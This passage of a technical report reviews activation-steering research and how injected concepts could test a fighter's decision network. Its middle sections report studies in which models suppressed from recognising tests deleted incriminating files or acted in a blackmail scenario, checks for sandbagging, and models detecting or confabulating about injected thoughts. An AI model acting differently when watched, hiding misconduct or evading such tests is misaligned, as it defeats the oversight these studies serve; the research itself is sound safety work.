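| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

The lead is large on the small model but only 0.022 on unseen concepts in the 9B model. I wouldn't read much into the smaller figure in either direction, because Jin and colleagues took the prompting scores from earlier work and had to pick their own unseen concepts, as AxBench's list isn't public.

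FLAS also needed training on somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts before it overtook prompting on unseen concepts in the small model, and the full version used about 16,000. The network it adds for the small model has 97.6 million parameters. Training rewards this network for making Gemma produce suitable text, regardless of how the change travels through the later layers. In a fighter, a network like this could learn to produce the expected action by itself, so it would need the same checks as the flexible maps in the theory section.

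### Average effects and single inputs

AxBench's scores are averages, and an average of 1 could mean that every reply scored 1 or that half scored 2 and half scored 0. The averages also don't show how consistently one method beats another across concepts. Difference of means had a 45% higher average steering score than autoencoder features, but did better on only 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half.

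Tan and colleagues had already looked at single inputs in 2024, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and attitudes. They measured the model's leaning towards the answer that shows the behaviour:

*m* = log [P(answer with the behaviour) / P(other answer)]

They then measured how fast *m* rises as the steering strength increases. For every behaviour, this rate varied widely between questions, and for some questions *m* fell, so the vector pushed the model the wrong way. In several of the 40 sets, *m* fell for almost half of the questions.

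Part of the variation came from the format of the answers. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was A, and others when it was B, even though the training pairs were balanced between the two. An injected F-16 might similarly work better on the left of the image than on the right, so an engineer should vary and record such details.

Tan and colleagues also applied vectors under prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt tended to work under the new ones, but the effects were weaker on average, especially in Qwen. Vectors carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback for testing, because an engineer injects the concept of an F-16 when the network would not otherwise behave as if it saw one.

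Braun found that the effect reversed on about a third of all test questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. If the effects follow a bell curve, this means their standard deviation is about 2.3 times their average. So a vector can have a clearly positive average effect and still be nearly useless for predicting what happens in one case.

The reversal rate is only a rough guide to how often injections fail, because a reversal doesn't always change the model's answer and a push in the right direction may be too small to change it. In the invented example earlier in this report, 10% of injections failed and 5% of the rest exposed faulty reasoning. If a third of injections failed instead, 1,000 runs would produce about 366 wrong actions. Failed injections would cause 333 of them, so an engineer who looked for faulty reasoning after each wrong action would be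 looking for the wrong fault about nine times out of ten.

### What predicts a reliable vector

Braun found two signs in the training data that a vector would be reliable. One is how well the differences from individual pairs agree with their average. Suppose one behaviour gives the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), and another gives (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both have the average (1, 0). The cosine similarity between each difference and the average is 0.98 for the first behaviour and 0.32 for the second, whose average describes neither pair well. Across the 36 behaviours, higher agreement was associated with larger effects and fewer reversals.

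The other sign is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector. Braun measures this as the distance between their averages divided by their typical spread:

*d*′ = |*μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻| / √(½(*σ*₊² + *σ*₋²))

If both groups are bell-shaped and equally wide, a *d*′ of 1 leaves 31% of each group on the wrong side of the midpoint, and a *d*′ of 4 leaves about 2%. Behaviours with a higher *d*′ were also easier to steer. An earlier paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), reports the same two relationships and suggests that steering is unreliable when no single coherent direction represents the behaviour.

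Both measures take little compute, since the engineer can calculate them from the recorded activations before injecting anything. But they have to use the steering vector itself. When Braun used a classifier's direction instead, it separated the groups completely even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. That separation is weak evidence, because 1,000 training points in 4,096 dimensions can almost always be separated perfectly, whatever their labels.

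High agreement may also be a sign that a behaviour is steerable, rather than what makes it steerable. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. These additions made the differences agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no more reliably. Vectors for the same behaviour could point in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, and still steer about equally well on average. So an engineer could use these measures to reject a concept that is unlikely to work, but can't make it work by choosing prompts that raise them. The measures also don't show which individual inputs will go wrong.

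### Other models and side effects

A method that works in one model may fail in another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two inject a task, such as giving the antonym of a word, so that the model performs it without examples in the prompt. One adds a function vector to the activation. This vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads (the separate parts of a layer's attention step) on prompts that contain examples. The other swaps the whole activation at one layer for a task vector, which is the activation at that layer from a prompt with examples.

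The original studies used only a handful of models. Da Silva and colleagues searched every layer for the best place to inject, but their results still varied greatly. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. Tan and colleagues had found that steerability depended more on the behaviour than on the model, but they compared only two models and used a different method. An engineer should assume that a success rate holds only for the network it was measured in, and measure it again after retraining.

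An injection can also succeed and change other things at the same time. Siu and colleagues steered three models to reduce false statements, bias or refusals, then measured the effect on everything else across 18 datasets. SteeringSafety, an expanded version of an earlier benchmark called SteeringControl, summarises the unwanted changes as

√(average of (*y*ₛ − *y*)²)

where *y* and *y*ₛ are the scores on an unrelated dataset before and after steering. Squaring stops a rise on one dataset from cancelling a fall on another.

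Some side effects were large and hard to foresee. Scores for social behaviour, which include flattery and claims to human traits, fell by up to 76%. Steering against false statements moved political answers by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Steering against refusals lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%. In the earlier version of the benchmark, scores for reasoning and factual accuracy changed relatively little, so researchers who checked only those would have missed most of the damage.

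An engineer testing a fighter's network would therefore need to check that injecting the concept of an F-16 does not change distance or heading, and also check outputs with no obvious connection to the injected aircraft, such as how the network treats a second aircraft. In the earlier benchmark, steering only when the current activation met a chosen condition often reduced side effects, with little loss of the intended effect. A laboratory test can do something similar by injecting only at the moment of the decision.

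### Too weak or too strong

An injection that is too weak has no visible effect, because the rest of the input outweighs it, and one that is too strong damages the output. In AxBench, increasing the strength made the model worse at following instructions with every steering method. In the earlier layers, it also eventually made the concept less evident in the text.

A simple model shows why one strength rarely suits every input. Suppose the real input favours its own topic by a margin *m*, and each unit of injection strength adds *g* to the injected topic. The injection wins if

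*αg* > *m*

while the output stays coherent only up to some strength *α*ₘₐₓ. With *g* = 0.5 and *α*ₘₐₓ = 8, the engineer can overcome margins of 1 and 3 with strengths just above 2 and 6. A margin of 6 would need a strength above 12, and the output breaks down first. At a fixed strength of 4, only the first of the three injections works. A clear camera image of an F-35 might present a larger margin than a hazy one, so an injected F-16 could fail in exactly the scenes where perception is best.

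FLAS widens the usable range but still has a limit. Its output remained usable at settings where the output of three other methods had collapsed. But when the researchers doubled *T* from 2 to 4 on the small model, the average fluency score was only about 0.85 out of 2.

### A false belief about a request

*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) shows how sharp this trade-off can be and describes an injection that largely avoided it. Ou asked models that write out their reasoning to compose a haiku about one topic, such as a cellphone, and injected another, such as a quark. The experiment used eight such pairs of topics.

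For standard steering, Ou took the average activation at the end of a request for a quark haiku and subtracted the average over requests for all eight topics. Ou added this vector at one layer while the model wrote its answer. The main comparison tested two layers and two strengths for each of the eight pairs, and 26 of the 32 combinations produced repetitive nonsense. In the coherent answers, the model did not treat the injected topic as the one requested. Ou then added the vector at several layers at once, with four strengths for each pair, but none of these runs produced a coherent haiku on the injected topic either.

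The more successful method replays a recorded sequence of states. The sequence runs through the layers of the network, not through time:

1. Run the model on "Write a haiku about a quark" and record the activations at the last few positions of the prompt, in each of a range of layers.
2. Average over those positions, and remove the part that Ou attributes to a shared background rather than to the topic.
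3. Run the model on the cellphone request and add what is left at the same layers and positions, at strength 1.
4. Let the model write its answer without further changes.

Ou steers the models by adding the recorded material to their current activations instead of replacing them. When Ou asked six models to repeat the request word for word, they gave the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic pair. Four models wrote haikus that could be scored, and 95 of those 96 haikus were about the injected topic. Injecting a different concept's recording had almost no such effect in the model where Ou checked this, so the result depended on the content of the recording and not just on disturbing the activations.

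Ou attributes the success to giving each layer something close to what it would have computed for a real quark request. In Ou's account, a standard vector strong enough to change the topic pushes the model into an unnatural state. This explanation is plausible and fits the Othello experiments, where later layers could undo an edit made at only one layer. But Ou added the recording only while the model read the prompt, and added the standard vector at every step of the answer, where repeated pushes could easily cause repetition. The two methods also used different strengths and removed the shared background differently. Adding the standard vector only during the prompt would help to show which difference mattered.

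The models kept writing about the injected topic even when the prompt contradicted it. Ou added warnings that something was wrong, that the model should reread the request, or that the user had asked for a haiku about a cellphone. Only 3% to 4% of the haikus were then about the true topic alone. When Ou put the wrong topic in the request instead of injecting it, a warning that named another topic changed the haiku in six of eight cases.

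In one model, 29% of the reasoning texts written after a warning explained the conflict between the request and the injected topic by inventing something the user had done. After Ou injected the concept of mitochondria into a request about blockchain, the model wrote that "they probably wanted blockchain but wrote mitochondria by mistake", and produced a haiku about mitochondria. The other 71% asserted the injected topic. None of the explanations mentioned tampering, although models in other experiments have sometimes reported an injected concept as foreign.

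Ou repeated the injection on the task in which a model completes a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. The attention heads that normally copy the name still attended to "Mary", but they output the injected name, "Alice". The later components processed the injected content as usual, as a test of decision logic requires.

The checks an engineer might use to tell whether an injection worked can mislead. During the haiku task, the model attended to the true topic two to three times more than usual, so a map of its attention would have suggested that the injection had failed. Yet blocking that attention didn't change the answer. The model's own account of the request could mislead in the same way. When the model repeated the request after a warning and mentioned the true topic, the haiku still failed to follow that topic in 83 of 90 cases.

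The result of 47 successes in 48 combinations is much better than the others in this section, but it covers eight topic pairs and mostly one kind of task. Ou also chose the range of layers separately for each model. A model without reasoning training showed only a weak effect. Even if the 48 results were independent, one failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11%. To show with 95% confidence that an injection fails less than 1% of the time, an engineer would need about 300 successes in a row, in scenes that differ as much as those in the test.

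## Injection used to test language models, and whether they notice

A language model may behave well because it recognises a staged scenario as a test, so testers learn little about what it would do in a real situation. Anthropic has tried to address this by weakening its models' internal representation of being tested. The researchers subtract a vector meant to represent "this is a test", whereas ordinary steering adds a vector.

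For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on the abilities and safety of a model it released in 2025, researchers collected 14 vectors. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between pairs of prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real scenario. The researchers subtracted these vectors at every token and measured how often the model took misaligned actions, meaning harmful or dishonest ones that its developers had tried to train out.

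The main test used 100 "honeypot" prompts, which offer the model a chance to do something unethical and get away with it. In one, the model works for a company and can delete incriminating files while nobody is logging its actions.

| Staged scenarios | Replies that mention a test, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, awareness weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
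| Sabotage of research, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Weakening any of the 14 vectors made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention a test less often on the honeypots, but only some of these changes led to misaligned actions. Even with the most effective vector weakened, it took misaligned actions slightly less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which did so on about 11% of the same prompts without any steering.

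Subtracting any large enough vector might make a model misbehave, so the researchers also subtracted ten randomly chosen autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the others. These reduced mentions of a test by less and produced no misaligned actions. That is good evidence that the direction mattered, though ten is a small sample. If one in four random features could cause misaligned actions, a sample of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time.

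The 8–9% figure is the highest result from 14 vectors, and Anthropic had tuned the strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without making the output incoherent, so it should not be read as the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. Anthropic also has no collection of real cases to compare it with, in which the model could have destroyed evidence and took the situation to be genuine. An engineer who injects an F-16, by contrast, can check the result against the network's response to a real one. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a parallel project in which researchers trained models to act differently when someone evaluates them, so they know in advance what successful steering should reveal.

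Anthropic also warns that a vector might combine awareness of a test with something like ethical restraint, so that subtracting it removes both. It thinks this is unlikely, because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. Another possibility it raises is that the steering damaged the model's reasoning. The steered model deleted the incriminating files without discussing the deletion, whereas the unsteered model usually discusses its misconduct.

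The researchers also checked whether the features matter when the model isn't being steered. They took 1,000 honeypot responses from an earlier version of the model, excluded those that mentioned a test, and used four of the features to predict which of the rest were misaligned. The predictions were only slightly better than chance, so the features probably play some part in ordinary behaviour but explain little of it.

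### Results on later models

Anthropic repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.5 with a more uniform procedure. The researchers subtracted each vector at the middle layer, scaled to a quarter of the length of the average activation there. This was about the strongest subtraction they could use before the model's replies became strange.

In automated audits, where another model invents scenarios and plays the other parts, weakening the awareness vectors modestly increased misaligned behaviour, but weakening random features also increased it, to a lesser degree. Anthropic concludes that part of the effect came from pushing the model into unfamiliar states. On tests of deception and flattery, some awareness vectors made the model behave worse and others made it behave better, and random features sometimes had effects just as large. A blackmail scenario was the only test where weakening some awareness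 vectors slightly increased misaligned behaviour and weakening random ones didn't. Every test therefore needs a random-vector control, since random vectors that have no effect on one set of scenarios may have one on the next.

The researchers also used the method to check whether Claude Opus 4.5 was deliberately underperforming. They weakened its representations of being tested and of refusing a request while it answered practical biology questions. Its scores didn't change significantly, so they found no sign that it was hiding what it knew.

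The steering made Claude Opus 4.6 somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more open to misuse in real conditions than ordinary tests suggest. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, even in real conversations. In that case, the steering removes an ability the model would normally have, so the test makes it look worse than it is. Mowshowitz says it should not be hard to find out which explanation is right.

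How often a model mentions a test is an increasingly poor measure of whether the steering has worked. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, released in 2026, often internally represents that it is being tested or graded without saying so. In Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found internal representations that largely distinguish tests from real use, though so far they have had only modest effects on behaviour.

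### Asking a model about an injected thought

All of these tests assume that the model doesn't detect the steering. If it did, it might conclude that researchers were experimenting on it, which would restore the belief the steering was meant to remove.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's models can report an injection:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record the activation at one layer, just before the reply. Subtract the average activation for the same prompt with other words. What remains is the vector for bread.
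2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so in half of the trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. Add the bread vector at the same layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer.

Lindsey counted a success only if the answer was coherent, reported an injection, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition is needed because a steered model may start talking about the injected concept, such as bread, and then infer from its own words that something is wrong.

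Claude Opus 4.1 met all four conditions in about 20% of trials at the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's publicly released models reported one, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Injecting the same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer is no.

The success rate depended heavily on layer and strength, peaking about two thirds of the way through the network at strengths of 2 and 4. The model usually didn't report weaker injections. Stronger ones dominated its answer, so that it would claim, for example, to see dust instead of reporting a thought about dust. With injections in later layers, the model sometimes denied any injected thought, accidentally used the injected word, and then corrected itself. In other cases the concept appeared in the denial itself. After an injection of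 "ocean", the model once denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

Random vectors were much harder to detect. They had no effect until Lindsey made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. At a suitable strength, subtracting a concept vector led the model to report an injection about as often as adding one did. Anthropic's evaluation tests work by subtraction, but this does not protect them from detection.

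These figures come from a model that had just read an explanation of the experiment, which a test engineer would not provide. Lindsey also asked the model, without this explanation, whether it was experiencing anything unusual. The share of "yes" answers rose from 20% without an injection to 42% with one, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model recognized the injected concept.

### Saying "yes" for the wrong reason

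If injections make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, a "yes" is weak evidence of detection. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than Lindsey's. Without an injection, the log-odds of "YES" over "NO" were −3.96, so "NO" was about 50 times as probable. The strongest injection at the first layer raised the log-odds by 3.19. After subtracting the starting value, the researchers could have reported 97.3% accuracy at detecting injections.

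But the same injection raised the log-odds by 3.22 for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999. The injection would usually not have changed the model's answer, because the log-odds would still have been negative (−3.96 + 3.19 = −0.77).

Hahami and colleagues then set two tasks in which a bias towards answering "yes" can't help. In one, they injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. It was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing. In the other, they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. Accuracy reached 83%, against 50% for guessing. The model did better than chance only when the injection came in the first few of its 32 layers.

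They traced the reason in a version of the task with five sentences. One layer after the injection, every attention head had shifted its attention most towards the altered sentence. The model then needed many more layers to turn this information into an answer, while the disturbance faded. An injection in a late layer leaves too few layers for the model to form an answer. Lindsey found that detection peaked much deeper in the network, but in a different model and task. An engineer therefore can't assume that an injection at any particular layer will go undetected.

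Larger models also lean towards answering "yes". Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Injection changed the answers to plain factual questions little. They then asked questions closer to the original, such as whether the researcher had injected a thought into a different model. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" to this as often as when asked about itself. Even at settings where the two rates differed clearly, the steered model answered in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that at the same settings, so they still think some of the detection is real. Using only factual questions as a control would have led to an overestimate of that detection.

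### Signals that don't reach the answer

A model that denies an injection may still contain information about it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) fixed the first exchange of a conversation in advance and added a concept vector only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed that exchange. They then removed the vector, asked the model whether there had been an injection, and measured the probability that its next word would be "yes". The text of the conversation was the same with and without an injection, so the model couldn't work out the answer from its own words.

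The injection raised this probability by an average of 21.1 percentage points across 16 versions of the prompt, nine concepts and ten separately trained vectors for each concept. Random noise of the same length raised it by 0.24 points. The size of the disturbance can't explain so large a gap, but the gap makes sense if the noise, like most random directions, was nearly perpendicular to any particular concept. The noise had a larger effect with one version of the prompt, where it added 10.9 points, compared with 45.1 for the concepts.

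The effect also varied greatly between prompts, around the average of 21.1 points. With a plain description of the experiment, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how a language model could access its earlier states, these probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%. A vaguely worded question preceded by meaningless filler text worked even better. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document had the opposite effect, raising the false alarm rate to 97%.

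Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a method called the logit lens, which takes activations from earlier layers and turns them into word probabilities using the network's final step. With an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers, so a tester who read only the model's replies would have missed most of the signal.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a possible cause in another model, Gemma 3 27B. Some features in its later layers, called gates, promote the answer "no" by default. A very large number of features in earlier layers respond to injections and suppress the gates. Resetting the 200 most important gates to their values without an injection reduced the share of injections that the model reported from 39.5% to 10.1%.

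Training seems to create this default. Before the stage of training that turns Gemma into a chat assistant, the model claimed to detect a thought in about 42% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. In the finished model, the tendency to refuse requests suppresses these reports. At a lower injection strength, removing the direction responsible for refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Detection rates in one model may therefore be a poor guide to those in a model trained slightly differently.

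### Does the model know what was injected?

Researchers disagree about whether these models detect the particular concept injected or only notice that something is unusual. Lederman and Mahowald argue for the second view, mainly because of the wrong answers they collected. The table leaves out garbled and off-topic replies, which were common at high injection strengths.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
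|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

When the models guessed wrong, they named common, concrete, pleasant things whatever concept was injected. If they had partial access to the concept, one would expect related guesses, such as "cake" for bread. Correct answers also came later than wrong ones. In Qwen, "apple" and other wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct names took between 15 and 43 words on average, depending on the layer.

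Lederman and Mahowald then stopped the steering at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began its reply. Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. On their account, the model first detects a disturbance and then guesses the concept, and continued steering sometimes pushes the guess towards the right word.

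The experiments on Gemma partly support this. Macar and colleagues began the model's reply with a sentence claiming to detect a thought about something, and let the model fill in the concept. It named the right one 57.7% of the time. Resetting the gates, which had removed most of the detection, lowered this only to 46.2%, so naming mostly uses a different pathway through the network. But some of the early features that feed the gates respond to particular concepts, such as geological terms in the case of granite, so detection depends partly on which concept was injected, even if its final step does not.

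Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have the best evidence that a concept's content survives after the injection ends. They removed the injected vector, then asked the model to give the concept's number from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. Because the answer was a number, a push towards the word "love", for example, wouldn't help the model choose 7. Under the best prompt, the answers carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that this shows only that the concept persists in the network, not that the model recognises it as injected.

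Some of the disagreement is about the word "introspection". According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Singh and others found that models can't reliably tell a change to their activations from a matching change to their input, which suggests a general anomaly detector. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an anomaly inside oneself can count as introspection, provided the report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of it into an answer. A test engineer doesn't need to settle this, because either kind of detection could change the model's behaviour.

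### A correct name as evidence about the vector

When testing whether an engineer can find a concept, it matters more that the model names the concept correctly than how it does so. Nobody tells the model what the vector stands for, so if it answers "bread" after researchers inject the bread vector, and hardly ever otherwise, the vector must carry something specific to bread. Lindsey made each word's vector from one short prompt, so the pattern that Porter and colleagues called "fuzzy at best" is fairly easy to find for common words in a large language model.

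This evidence is weaker the more often the model gives the same name for other injections. Results from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, for the prompt with the explanatory document, illustrate this. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen when another concept was injected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 35.9% | 2.8 |
| Truth | 95.6% | 24.1% | 4.0 |
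| Love | 38.9% | 0.6% | about 68 |

The model identified "programming" correctly much more often than "love", but it also chose "programming" more than a third of the time when another concept was injected. A correct answer of "love" is therefore far better evidence that the model noticed the injection. An answer of "apple" from Qwen3-235B would be very weak evidence.

A model's failure to name an injected concept is almost no evidence that the vector is faulty. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues first checked that their vectors worked in ordinary steering, where the cat vector made the model talk about cats. But under the prompt that gave the best results overall, the model never picked cats from the list.

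A model may also name an injected concept correctly when the vector carries little more than the word. Macar and colleagues note that adding a bread direction in a late layer can make the model output the word "bread" without much processing in between. For the F-16 test, the engineer needs the concept that the network uses to decide what to do. The vision-language experiments described earlier showed that an injected object can appear in a caption while hardly affecting the answer to a direct question. A fighter's network that outputs only actions can't name anything, so this check isn't available for it.

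### When detection would spoil a test

The random-vector control helps check whether a model is reacting only to being altered. If the alteration alone changed its behavior, random vectors should change it too. But this works only if the model detects the random vectors about as often as the vector under test, and pure noise clearly fails that condition. Anthropic's random autoencoder features are a better choice because many of them represent something. A more careful control would use unrelated concepts that, when measured in separate runs, the model reports about as often as the vector under test.

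Detecting steering doesn't necessarily cancel its effect. Macar and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa, who trained models to report steering with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false alarms, including for concepts absent from the training. According to the summary of that work in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, being able to detect steering did not go together with resisting it. The summary also concludes, awkwardly for testers, that a steered model might comply *because* it has detected the steering.

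An injection can also make a model treat altered behaviour as normal. Lindsey forced Claude Opus 4.1 to give the irrelevant answer "bread", and in its next reply the model called this an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations before the forced answer, the model accepted the answer as intended. The models given injected haiku requests in the previous section similarly invented reasons for the topic and never mentioned tampering.

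A fighter's network has probably never been trained to answer questions about itself, as chat models have, and it may have no representation of being tested. It could still react to a disturbance. In Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary attention heads located the altered sentence, and Hahami and colleagues found no need to assume a special circuit for introspection. An engineer could check whether the fighter's network reacts to injection by replacing its representation of a real F-16 in view with one recorded from another F-16 in a similar scene. This swap should not change the network's action, so if it does, the swap itself is affecting the decision.

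## How engineers test decisions without injecting into a trained network

Checking an injection takes a lot of work, and some of the checks need pictures that nobody has. An engineer who can influence the design, or who only needs to answer a narrower question, has other ways to find out how a fighter's network would treat an F-16. Each method has a drawback, usually a loss of performance, realism or the ability to tell a perception fault from a reasoning fault.

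### Modules that pass readable results

The most direct way round the problem is to build the system from separate modules. In the object recogniser that Porter and colleagues sketch (see the first section), one module finds the endpoints of edges and another joins edges into vertices. Later modules build shapes from the vertices, group the shapes that belong to one object, and name the object from how its shapes are arranged. A separate module estimates the distance.

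Readable contents make test data easy to produce. To test the vertex module, the engineer needs lists of edges rather than photographs, and a short program can generate millions of these lists with the correct answers attached.

Porter and colleagues call their procedure cascading compositional verification:

1. Work out from the design what information passes between the modules.
2. Inject synthetic values into each module separately and check its output.
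3. Starting with the last module, add the earlier ones one at a time, injecting values at the front of the growing chain.
4. Starting with the first module, add the later ones one at a time.

Standard compositional verification tests the modules separately and assumes that the whole works if the parts do. Porter and colleagues don't recommend relying on this approach, because these systems may contain feedback, may not be deterministic, and may depend on interactions that can't be seen in any single module.

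Even a simple chain can fail this way. Suppose the edge module always places endpoints within two pixels of their correct positions, which is all its test requires. The vertex module passes its own test perfectly, but in that test the engineer gave it exact endpoints. When the two run together, edges that should meet stop a pixel or two apart, and the vertex module misses half the corners.

Errors also accumulate. If five modules are each correct 98% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are correct only about 90% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because haze that blurs the edges also makes the distance harder to estimate. Porter and colleagues say that statisticians at their institute have a method for carrying the uncertainty from single-module tests through the chain, but they don't consider the problem fully solved.

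With a joint between perception and decision, the F-16 test is almost as easy as in the two lines of code at the start of this report. How much performance the system loses depends on what the joint leaves out. If it passes only "F-16", the decision module can't take into account that perception had low confidence, or that the aircraft had its landing gear down. Porter and colleagues themselves see value in letting a system learn regularities that people are not aware of, and a joint that passes only named contents keeps those regularities from reaching the decision module. The designers can add fields to recover some of the performance, but each field is another thing to vary in the test. Ten yes-or-no fields have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million.

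There are practical obstacles too. The programmes that Porter and colleagues had encountered refused to share information about their systems' decision-making with testers, and some would not allow recording equipment inside. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could also attack a port for injecting values.

### One network with a readable layer

Designers can keep a single network and force one of its layers to be readable. Koh and colleagues developed this idea in 2020 under the name concept bottleneck models. The first half of the network, *g*, turns an image *x* into a short list of concept values, and the second half, *f*, sees nothing but that list:

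*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

Training needs a label for every concept as well as for the final answer. If the two halves train together, the network minimises

(error in *ŷ*) + *λ* × (total error in *ĉ*)

where a larger *λ* makes the concept values more faithful to their labels. To correct a concept at test time, a person overwrites one entry of *ĉ* and runs *f* again. This is injection, but nobody has to search for the concept, because training fixed its place in advance.

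Koh and colleagues tried this on knee X-rays, which the network graded for arthritis using clinical signs such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, which it identified using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, and replacing two predicted concepts with the true ones cut the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird photographs, networks with a bottleneck misidentified roughly 20% to 24% of the test images, compared with about 17.5% for an ordinary network.

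Networks whose second half had trained on true concept labels responded best to corrections, but they were less accurate on the bird task when no corrections were made. A test engineer would probably still want that version, though a buyer comparing accuracy scores might reject it.

Some bottlenecks pass unbounded scores rather than probabilities, so it is not always obvious what number to write in: "true" could mean 3 or 30. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the values seen in training, which avoids the most obvious kind of unnatural state.

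Correcting a concept also differs from the F-16 test because a correction makes the list match the picture, whereas the engineer wants to write "F-16" while the camera shows something else. The second half doesn't receive the camera image, so only other entries in the list can contradict the injected value. If the list still includes "twin tail fins", it describes an aircraft that doesn't exist, so the engineer has to change the related entries as well.

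### When the concept values carry something else

The readable layer may carry information beyond what its labels describe, which researchers call leakage. In an invented example, a fighter's network gives "F-16" a value of 0.97 when the aircraft is over a runway and 0.91 when it is over water. Both values clearly mean yes, so anyone checking the concept would be satisfied. But the second half of the network has learned to hold fire above 0.94 and attack below it, because nearly all the aircraft over runways in training were friendly.

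The network passes the test by holding fire when the engineer sets the value to 1.0, but in flight it attacks an F-16 over the sea.

Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with handwritten digits. They gave a network concept values for only two digits, then had it classify images of other digits as odd or even. Neither concept applied to these images, yet the network did better than guessing, so the values must have carried other information about the digits.

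The engineer can look for leakage by injecting values across the whole range that real F-16s produce, instead of just 1.0. In the example, injecting 0.91 would reveal the fault. The designers can also train the halves separately and round each value to 0 or 1 before passing it on. That closes this particular leak, but it also discards uncertainty that should inform a fighter's decision whether to shoot. Leakage often improves accuracy because it lets through useful information that the list of concepts left out. The engineer should therefore be a little suspicious of a bottleneck that has a short list of concepts but loses no accuracy.

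Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed a less restrictive design in 2020, called concept whitening. It adjusts a layer's activations so that every axis has the same variance and no two axes vary together, then rotates them so that examples of each chosen concept lie far along an axis of their own:

*h*′ = *Q*ᵀ*W*(*h* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average activation, *W* does the whitening and *Q* the rotation. They reported little or no loss of accuracy.

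Whitening addresses one problem from the section on probes. In the two-axis example there, the best detector and the difference of means pointed in different directions because the axes varied together. After whitening, they point the same way for data distributed like that, so the same axis can be used for reading and writing. But whitening doesn't separate the runway from the F-16 if most F-16 photographs in the training set show one.

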